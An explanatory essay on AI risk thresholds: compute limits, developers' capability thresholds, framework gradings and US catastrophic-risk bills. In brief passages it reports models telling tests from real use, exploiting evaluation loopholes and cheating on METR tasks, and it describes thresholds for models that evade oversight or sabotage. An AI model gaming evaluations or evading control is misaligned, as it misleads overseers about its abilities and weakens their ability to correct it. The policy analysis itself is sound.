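Outsiders can also check the compute figure, at least in principle. A company that rents out computing power can see how many chips a customer used and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Cheating is difficult too, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods will generally get a weaker model. It could more easily lower its score on a particular test without weakening the model much.

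Training costs rise with compute, so a compute threshold mostly exempts small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the compute for a training run in 2024 cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

From these premises they conclude that compute should be an initial filter. A crude measure can justify light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, but whether to require expensive safeguards should depend on the test results. They allow for some precautions in the meantime, such as protecting the weights, as long as the developer can drop these precautions if the model proves harmless. Other laws, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, work similarly. The Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks, although a large platform is not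 necessarily harmful.

Compute thresholds can also help with dangers that nobody has foreseen. Under a capability threshold, developers look for a particular ability. A compute threshold selects models by how much compute was used to train them, so it can bring an unusual model under examination before anyone has identified what might be wrong with it, though the examiners must then work out what to look for.

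*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, makes the practical case for using compute thresholds to decide which models to evaluate. It appeared soon after California's governor vetoed that year's bill and questioned whether the number of computations was the right test. The article argues that if regulators dropped the thresholds and measured dangerous capabilities directly, they would have to require expensive evaluations of every new model, including thousands that were very unlikely to be dangerous. Large companies could afford this, but many startups could not. The article accepts that thresholds would miss some dangerous models, but predicts that new dangers will appear first in the largest ones. Its argument depends heavily on that prediction, which is also the focus of most objections.

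### Objections to compute as a measure

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that fixed thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she misdescribes the existing rules, which mostly use compute to decide which models to examine more closely. This answers her first objection but not her second, since an outdated threshold will miss dangerous models. The European Commission can designate models below its threshold, but only if somebody notices them first.

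Some evidence supports Hooker. According to Erben and colleagues, a language model once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 per cent on the school mathematics test, but after specialised fine-tuning, a model with only 125 million parameters reached 63 per cent. However, the small models seem to lack the larger ones' ability to reason across many subjects. This suggests that compute predicts general ability better than skill at a single task. A regulator may still care a great deal about a single task, such as breaking into computer networks.

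Techniques applied after pre-training further weaken the link between training compute and capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26, a bigger difference than that between the European and American thresholds. Heim and Koessler expected such gains to have a limit and suggested that regulators set thresholds lower to leave a margin for them. They wrote this before DeepSeek's R1 showed how much post-training could improve a model's reasoning.

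Compute used at run time is harder to deal with. A model can often give a better answer if it works on a problem for longer, so what it can do depends partly on how much its user is willing to pay. Transformer suggests that lawmakers could count this compute as well. But run-time compute varies with each use, so the same weights could go from below a threshold to above it because a customer bought more chips. A law could instead require developers to test a model with a large amount of run-time compute. That would help evaluate a model once it had been selected for testing, but it wouldn't help decide which models to select.

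The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that decentralised training also threatens compute thresholds. A developer would spread the work over chips in many places instead of using one large data centre, so no single operator would see the whole run. Transformer replies that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. This is persuasive for the largest developers, but much less so at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, where the computing costs about $7 million by Heim and Koessler's figure. Many groups could raise that much, and some may not worry about their reputation with regulators.

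Even for ordinary training, regulators still rely largely on what developers tell them, because outside checks are mostly just proposals. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare each developer's two estimates, keep a list of large computing clusters, protect whistleblowers, and investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Regulators could also require cloud companies to identify their biggest customers, as banks do, but Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act gives anyone the authority to obtain cloud companies' data.

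### How quickly a threshold ages

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, the compute required falls to a tenth after log 10 ÷ log *r* years. At a threefold yearly improvement, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 after about 2.1 years. The same drop takes about 3.3 years at a twofold improvement and about 1.3 years at a sixfold improvement.

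Nobody has a firm figure for the real rate, and it may differ from one capability to another. Measuring it by experiment would involve training models with and without a particular improvement to see how much the improvement contributes. Erben and colleagues say this is prohibitively expensive and ask whether regulators could pay for it. Until somebody runs these experiments, lawmakers can't know whether a threshold will last one year or three.

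Developers have mostly used these savings to make their models more powerful. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, leading developers go from 10^25 to 10^26 in about a year and a half. A fixed threshold therefore becomes outdated, because more models cross it, including many no longer near the frontier, and the models below it become more capable.

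Regulators might update a compute threshold for either of two aims, but these require opposite changes, so no single number can serve both. If the aim is to examine whatever is newest and least understood, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. If the aim is to catch every model above some level of capability, it should fall as efficiency improves. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^25, the largest runs grow fourfold a year, and efficiency improves threefold a year. After two years, the first aim requires a threshold of 1.6 × 10^26 and the second requires about 1.1 × 10^24, a difference of a factor of 144.

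The European Commission must adjust the EU's threshold when technological developments require it. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26, because the present one would cover too many older models that probably carry no systemic risk. They would aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review the number twice a year. They also suggest tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size, so that it would rise automatically. Their study does not represent the Commission's position.

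Governments have also pressed for a change. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, a different reason from the experts'. In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) noted in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update, though tens of models looked likely to cross the threshold within months. The Commission can make the change without new legislation, so the delay suggests that the power to update a threshold does not ensure that it will be used promptly.

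A higher threshold would also miss some capable models. Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, says Anthropic told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the leading models of early 2025, was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. A regulator that examined only models above 10^26 FLOP would have had no reason to examine it, and would have learned about its abilities from the developer or the newspapers. Raising the EU's threshold makes sense if officials would otherwise be too busy to examine any model properly, but they would then have to rely more on the designation power.

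### Adding a test of money or size

Some lawmakers have combined compute with a financial test, and the effect depends on whether a model must meet both conditions or only one. According to Transformer, versions of California's vetoed bill would have covered models that exceeded a compute threshold, cost more than a certain amount, or had capabilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge" but worthwhile, because an efficiently trained model could fall below the compute threshold and still meet the capability test. Under the law California eventually passed, a developer has the heavier duties only if it both trains a model above 10^26 FLOP and exceeds the $500 million revenue limit.

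A revenue test spares companies that could not afford the compliance work, but a company's revenue is a poor indicator of how powerful its model is. A new company could train a very powerful model with its investors' money before selling anything, and would avoid the heavier duties.

A spending test is a better measure than a compute threshold because, if it covers the whole cost of development, it can also count spending on data and experiments, which the compute total may leave out. But it goes out of date even faster. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. If training efficiency also triples each year, the same budget buys the equivalent of about 17 times as much training after two years. To keep covering models with the same capabilities, a legislature would have to cut the dollar threshold by almost the same factor,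 and it would soon be regulating small companies it had meant to exempt.

Heim and Koessler think the more useful additions are a count of users, to catch the most widely used models, and an evaluation of capabilities, to catch the most capable ones. A developer can evaluate a model's capabilities before release but can't count its users until afterward. Capabilities are a better guide to risk than compute is, but they are much harder to measure.

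## Capability thresholds

A developer can calculate a model's training compute from the number of chips and how long they ran, but applying a capability threshold takes five steps that link a real-world danger to a test result. The developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might do harm with an AI model's help and how. It then identifies the capability those people would need the model to have. Finally, it chooses a test as a proxy for that capability, sets a pass mark, and decides what happens to a model that reaches it.

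Meta's framework has one of the clearer examples, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). In Meta's threat model, someone uses a model to break into a company's up-to-date, well-protected network with no human help, then holds the company to ransom or steals its secrets, for much less than criminals charge for such work today. Meta links this threat to the ability to solve complex "capture the flag" challenges as well as a professional. In these exercises, a player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. Because the threshold is based on these exercises rather than on attacks on real companies, its value depends on the reasoning that connects the two.

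### From the threat to the description

Most developers track two to four kinds of danger, and Stelling and colleagues found that most do not explain why they left out the others. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios, so outsiders usually can't check whether a threshold corresponds to a plausible attack.

A developer can also identify a danger correctly but misjudge who is likely to cause it. In May 2025, Anthropic dropped its requirement that security for more dangerous models withstand sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that a biological attack was more likely to involve large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards than an employee stealing its weights. If that reasoning is mistaken, Anthropic could correctly recognise a model as dangerous and still protect it too little against insiders.

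The developer also has to describe the capability, usually in terms of "help" or "uplift". These words imply a comparison with what people could do otherwise. Suppose an amateur has a 1 per cent chance of making a weapon unaided, 2 per cent with the best model of 2023, 8 per cent with last year's best model and 10 per cent with a new one. The new model raises the unaided chance tenfold, but raises the chance with last year's model by only a quarter. A developer that compared each model only with the one before could release a very dangerous model after a series of increases that each looked harmless.

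Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. For its threshold on new kinds of weapon, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best models of 2023. Both baselines stay fixed as other models improve. How much help a model must give to cross a threshold is mostly still unclear. According to Stelling and colleagues, most frameworks use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful".

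### From the test to the pass mark

A test can overstate what a model would do in the world. A capture-the-flag challenge has a solution that someone has already found, and usually nobody is defending the target. A test can also understate it, because a determined criminal may work harder to get results from a model than the testers did. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore calls for testers to give models extra run-time compute and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. These additions don't help much if the model behaves differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

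Even a good test gives an uncertain result if testers can run it only a few times. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had Anthropic's Mythos Preview attempt a simulated attack ten times, and the model completed it three times. The success rate was 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent. Three or more successes would be unlikely if the true rate were 7 per cent, as would three or fewer if it were 65 per cent.

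If a developer had set its pass mark at a 50 per cent success rate, Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts would not reliably show that it fell below the mark, because a model with a true success rate of 50 per cent would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about 17 per cent of the time. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the confidence interval would narrow to about 21 to 40 per cent, and the testers could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 50 per cent.

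The pass mark might still be wrong. An attacker can often try again, and at a success rate of 30 per cent, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 97 per cent. At a success rate of 7 per cent, it is still slightly above one half. Real defenders might notice the early failures and block later attempts, so these figures are probably too high. But a pass mark of one half makes sense only if the attacker in the threat model gets a single try.

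METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated, so more attempts would not have resolved the uncertainty.

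If a rule applied at 40 hours, roughly a working week, the scoring method alone would decide whether it covered GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that gets the right answer by exploiting a flaw in the test hasn't shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its skill at long projects. Counting it as a failure hides the model's ability to find and exploit flaws, which matters to anyone worried about hacking or loss of control. The developer has to decide from its threat model which ability matters, and it should do so before it sees the score.

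Google DeepMind allows for error by setting an "alert threshold" below each capability level it considers critical. The alert is supposed to go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to a copy of Google's model card published by ConductAtlas. An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. But Google DeepMind may raise the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too low, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason for the change.

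### What the current thresholds cover

The three developers' current lists differ a good deal.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | High and Critical levels | One critical and one tracked level, which also cover nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | None | High and Critical levels | One critical level |
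| Manipulation | None | None since 2025 | One critical level, described as exploratory |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | High and Critical levels | Two critical levels |
| Models that undermine human control | One threshold | Research categories | One tracked level |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. A separate threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting a kind of expert so rare that there may be only hundreds in the world.

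Anthropic has revised this threshold once. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), the threshold covered significant help with weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The May revision lowered the amount of damage required but also required the model to do more, so it could cover some models that version 3.0 did not, while excluding others.

The two remaining thresholds concern automated research and misaligned systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend). The misalignment threshold applies when a system is heavily relied on, has access to sensitive assets, and is capable enough that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A model could therefore cross this threshold without further training if its developer gave it more access.

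Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, even though Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack. The company says it wants to limit the policy to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, meaning harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Its published risk reports must cover at least the listed threats, so they can also discuss hacking, but no listed condition requires them to.

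OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and one at the Critical level could open new routes. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help.

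Stelling and colleagues list OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm must be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Requiring that a danger be measurable is understandable, since a threshold can't be applied without measurement, but it keeps dangers off the list for as long as they are poorly understood. OpenAI puts some of these dangers, including a model's ability to copy itself and its ability to hide what it can do, in research categories, which it studies without setting High and Critical levels.

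OpenAI has also removed persuasion from its list of dangers. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company stopped specifically evaluating it, although its recent models had reached "medium" risk in that category. Five months later, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind was adding a critical level for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The two companies had looked at much the same evidence and disagreed about whether the danger belonged on the list.

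In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities, which leaves a gap for the new rewrite to fill.

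Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, adding tracked levels for dangers less extreme than those covered by its critical levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the change but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

One of Google DeepMind's critical levels applies when people have already used a model to speed up AI development well beyond historical rates. Past acceleration is easier to establish than a prediction, but the level is reached only after the acceleration has happened. Google DeepMind is also unusually explicit that it will treat a model that reaches none of its framework's levels as posing an acceptable risk, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. This inference is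 valid only if the list of levels is complete, though Google DeepMind says that it keeps looking for other dangers and that Google has separate policies for other kinds of risk.

### Why Anthropic gave up fixed safety levels

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, each with a specific list of required controls. It also required testers to use 1 per cent of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities, and to leave a sixfold buffer before the next threshold.

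Anthropic loosened much of this in October 2024. It stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and because its best tests were changing too often for its board to approve each one. It dropped the sixfold buffer because the science wasn't good enough to determine how large a buffer should be. The instructions became less exact, but the burden of proof shifted towards showing safety, since developers now had to make the case that a model was well short of the thresholds.

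The same revision shows that an early threshold can require unnecessarily strong safeguards. Anthropic had required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, partly because it wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It later concluded that the abilities it had described didn't justify those safeguards, so reaching the threshold would now lead only to more testing and faster preparation.

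In March 2025, Anthropic gave up another commitment, to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It said that dangerous capabilities did not arrive in neat groups, so it would instead review the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic still promised at the start of version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

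Version 3.0 ended that unconditional promise and stopped defining future safety levels by lists of controls, which Anthropic had found too rigid. Anthropic says it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, or on which safeguards the model will need. For each threshold, it now describes the argument a developer should be able to make. At the threshold for known biological weapons, for example, the developer should have a strong argument that neither using the model nor stealing its weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

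Anthropic's other reason was competition: it argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. It therefore presents the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and makes its own commitments to delay depend partly on what competitors do. This reason is independent of the problem with evaluations, because a company could admit that it doesn't know which tests will matter and still promise not to release a model until it has a convincing argument for safety.

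Replacing lists of controls with arguments is a move from rules towards a standard. The change makes sense because many of Anthropic's earlier rules went out of date, but somebody has to apply a standard. Anthropic acknowledges that people may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and says that third parties would ideally judge the arguments. But under version 3.4, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final judgement. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a risk report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's oversight bodies, asks for one.

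### A threshold for doubled progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research looks more exact than the others because it includes numbers. A model can reach it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

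"Doubles" needs some care here because AI progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much compute each year and get three times as much out of it through better methods. Together these give a ninefold "effective scaleup". At twice the speed, two years of progress would fit into one:

9 × 9 = 81

If a normal year brings a 9-fold scaleup, a year with an 18-fold scaleup would not be enough, because it would contain only about 1.3 years of normal progress (log 18 ÷ log 9 ≈ 1.3).

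These differences are large, but measurements of AI progress are rough. Suppose Anthropic could estimate a year's scaleup only to within a factor of three. It might then estimate a 27-fold scaleup whether the true figure was the normal ninefold or 81-fold. That estimate would suggest progress at one and a half times the normal speed, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether anything unusual had happened or whether its model had crossed the threshold. It would also have to separate the effect of automation from that of extra staff and chips.

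The baseline has also been a problem. Version 3.0 compared progress with the years 2018 to 2024. By version 3.4, the policy compared it with both the speed Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained speed it had seen without much help from AI. The July revision also settled what happens if AI tools only offset a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to threefold a year without AI, but AI research tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the speed of progress, because ninefold growth equals two years of threefold growth, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold met.

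Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, whereas in this case the overall trend might simply continue. That is defensible, but if the cause of the slowdown went away, progress could jump to 81-fold with little warning. Anthropic could act earlier if it foresaw the jump, because it also counts an expected doubling. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

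Companies also set their thresholds at different speeds of progress. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, includes a threshold at which developing a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. On Anthropic's example figures, five times the normal speed would be a scaleup of 9^5, or about 59,000-fold, a year. The two companies measure progress somewhat differently, so the comparison is rough, but research could accelerate a great deal after reaching Anthropic's threshold and before reaching OpenAI's.

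### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, graded twelve developers' frameworks in December 2025 against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups, covering how a developer identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs its own decisions. A framework could score from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, with 0 meaning that it did not mention the practice. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two more checked the results for consistency.

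Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, and OpenAI scored 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 per cent, the median was 18, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. A developer that matched the best score on every criterion would still reach only 54 per cent.

Eight of the twelve developers scored 10 per cent or less for quantitative capability thresholds. None scored above 10 per cent for setting measurable safeguard targets, such as how often users may get past a released model's safeguards. No developer committed to a process for finding dangers outside its existing categories, and all twelve scored 10 per cent or less on that criterion. Amazon and G42 did suggest that attempts to attack their models might reveal new risks.

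Stelling and colleagues graded what the frameworks promise, so the low totals do not prove that the companies are unsafe. A careful company with a thin document could score lower than a careless one with a thorough document. They also gave credit for having a threshold even if it was too high to catch a dangerous model. Graders could reasonably disagree about whether a vague sentence deserves 25 or 50 per cent. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

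The grading method also favours rules, because developers gain marks for specifying their tests and safeguards in advance. Anthropic largely gave up that practice in version 3.0 of its policy. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2, and the newer version would probably lose marks on those criteria, though it might gain some for its provisions on outside review. Whether that would be fair depends on whether Anthropic was right that its earlier specifications were not worth keeping. The finding about unknown dangers doesn't depend on this dispute, because developers with flexible frameworks need a way to look for such dangers at least as much as those with rigid ones.

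### When a developer cannot rule it out

Developers sometimes act before they know whether a model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. Help Net Security noted in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that this was a preliminary assessment and not a classification. OpenAI still tightened its security, monitored all of Astra's work as an agent and paused internal activities that didn't meet the new requirements.

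Some thresholds already allow for uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous. Google DeepMind's tracked level for stealth applies when a model can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control.

The main reason to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when in doubt is that unnecessary safeguards would do much less harm than missing ones. Suppose strict safeguards would cost a developer $500 million in delays and would prevent a $200 billion disaster if the model turned out to be dangerous. They are worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 400. If they would reduce that chance by only a tenth, the break-even point rises to 1 in 40, still far below what most people would call proof. Safeguards also take time to build, so a developer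 that waits for proof may not have them in time.

Applying a threshold whenever there is doubt about whether a model is dangerous also gives developers a better reason to test properly. If a threshold applied only once somebody had proved that a model was dangerous, a company could stay below it by running weak tests. When doubt is enough, a company that runs weak tests must keep the safeguards until better tests show it doesn't need them.

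On the other hand, hardly anything can be ruled out completely. A model with a true success rate of 26 per cent on an attack would still fail ten attempts in a row about one time in twenty. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent, testers need 59 failures in a row, and the result applies only to that particular test. As models improve and tests become too easy to separate them, "cannot rule out" could come to cover every frontier model, and the threshold would no longer distinguish between them.

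Precaution also has drawbacks for the public. OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber abilities should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, but defenders can't use a model that is withheld. The Free Press Journal reported that a significant number of research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity were still on hold later in August. Some of that research may well have been useful for safety.

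A sensible compromise is to let doubt trigger precautions that the developer can reverse, such as better security, monitoring and limiting access to trusted testers, but to require stronger evidence for an indefinite ban on release. The developer should also say in advance how much doubt is enough. It could treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever the upper end of the 95 per cent interval is above the pass mark. Under this rule, Mythos Preview's three successes in ten would count as crossing a pass mark of one half, while 30 successes in 100 would not. The cutoff would still be somewhat arbitrary, but the developer couldn't choose it after seeing the results.

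Doubt about a capability can trigger these precautions only if the developer has already defined a threshold for it. OpenAI has had no threshold for persuasion since 2025, so doubt about a model's persuasive abilities cannot trigger them, however worrying those abilities might be.

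## Named risks and minimum harm in US laws and bills

Company policies mostly use capability thresholds, whereas American legislators have usually described the harm they want to prevent. Their typical trigger requires both a named risk and a minimum amount of harm. If a model breaks into a hospital's computers and the hospital loses $20 million, the case doesn't qualify because the loss is too small, even though the risk is named. A $5 billion panic set off by a model's bad financial advice would be large enough, but it doesn't qualify either because bad advice isn't a named risk.

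Listing specific risks spares developers from answering for everything that can go wrong with a general-purpose product. Setting a minimum level of harm leaves smaller accidents and crimes to the police, courts and insurers who already deal with them. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, all current US bills set this minimum high, at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts harms to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which are hard to measure in casualties.

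Later drafters have copied the figures of 50 people and $1 billion from California's Senate Bill 53 almost unchanged, but they have greatly changed what happens when a model reaches them.

### California's definition

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material, and must arise from building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. The model must materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property loss. All this harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

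- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). Because other foundation models don't count as sources, a developer can't excuse its model by showing that last year's model gave the same advice, so danger can't grow through a series of small increases that each escape the definition.

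The list counts a cyberattack only if nobody is meaningfully supervising the model, so a criminal who personally directs a model through a $2 billion attack seems to fall outside it. This is a strange gap, since the list includes expert help with a nerve agent even when a human is in charge, but not expert help with malicious software.

In SB 53, the definition mainly determines which dangers large developers must cover in their published frameworks. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. A developer that finds a catastrophic risk in its model can still release the model under SB 53 if it follows its own framework and doesn't mislead the public about the risk.

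### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals mainly for the federal government. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Unlike California's revenue test, the spending test would cover a company that has no sales yet.

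The framework recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's, but focused developers' duties on four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic chose these because it thought the harm would be severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. It expected the list might need to change.

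Anthropic offered more than one option for stopping a dangerous model. Under one, an agency could act if an assessment found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards, if the developer had not published a required report, or if the developer had not given its outside evaluator enough time or access. The agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. None of these grounds required the danger to be imminent. Anthropic also suggested ways to restrain the agency, such as requiring it to sue for every remedy.

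The company then turned its proposals into a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, and showed it to members of Congress. Politico reported on the draft on 16 October. The draft is early and private, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in its summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), so its wording may well change.

According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above California's minimum. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls. The reported grounds for blocking a model do not include a missing report or automated research, the fourth danger on Anthropic's June list.

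Press accounts list the same three categories but describe them differently. Reuters and Business Today refer to the creation of a biological weapon, which would include terrorists making one with a model's advice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* describes the model itself creating or releasing the weapon. Taken literally, that would exclude the terrorists, who are the main worry. The broader reading is more likely, since Business Today also reported that the draft mirrors California's language, which covers a model that only helps. Bloomberg also refers to AI going beyond human control, while the other two refer to the developer's control. A model that defied a customer but could still be shut down by its developer might fit only one of these descriptions.

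Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

### Five invented cases

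If the draft follows SB 53 as closely as Business Today reported, the power to halt applies to a model only if all six conditions are met. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must also be imminent. The model must materially contribute to the harm. The harm must exceed the floor, arise from a single incident and come from one of the three listed sources.

Two models with the same 40 expected deaths can pose very different risks. If a model will almost certainly kill about 40 people, it is below the floor unless at least 11 others are seriously injured, since the floor counts the dead and the injured together. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of killing 4,000 people, the possible harm is far above the floor, and the question is whether a 1 per cent chance is "material", a term California's statute does not quantify. A 1 per cent chance of killing 100 people, which averages one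 death, might therefore count when 40 near-certain deaths would not. A legislature could reasonably reserve an emergency power for disasters that overwhelm ordinary institutions, but the floor is then a poor guide to which model is more dangerous.

A model that hacks into thirty banks over several months and takes $50 million from each causes $1.5 billion in losses, but no single theft comes close to the minimum harm set by the law. The government could argue that the thefts were one incident because the same model committed them by the same method. The developer would argue that they were separate incidents because each had a different victim and date. This is a serious weakness in a law about software, because much of the danger of a capable model is that it can easily repeat a moderately harmful act. A drafter could fix it by adding up all the losses that a model causes in the same way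 within a year.

A model that guides a small group through making a nerve agent and releasing it in a crowded station could easily exceed the minimum harm in Anthropic's draft bill. The bill would still not cover the model, because chemical weapons are not on its list of risks. Anthropic's own safety policy puts chemical and biological weapons under the same threshold, so the company could treat the model as dangerous while the government had no power under the bill to halt it. Anthropic may have left chemical weapons out because they don't spread from person to person and usually kill fewer people, but the bill's minimum harm already excludes less harmful attacks.

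**Mass manipulation.** Suppose a model persuades millions of people to refuse a vaccine, and thousands of them die. Manipulation isn't on the list, and adding it wouldn't be enough. The deaths would follow from many separate decisions over many months, so the government would struggle to identify a single incident or prove how much the model had contributed.

Requiring imminent harm makes sense for an emergency power, but the requirement works badly for biological weapons. A group that gets advice from a model today might need two years of laboratory work before it can attack. By the time the attack is imminent in the ordinary sense, the group already has the advice, so halting the model achieves little. The same problem arises when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards. A better test would measure imminence from the last moment when halting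 the model could still prevent the harm.

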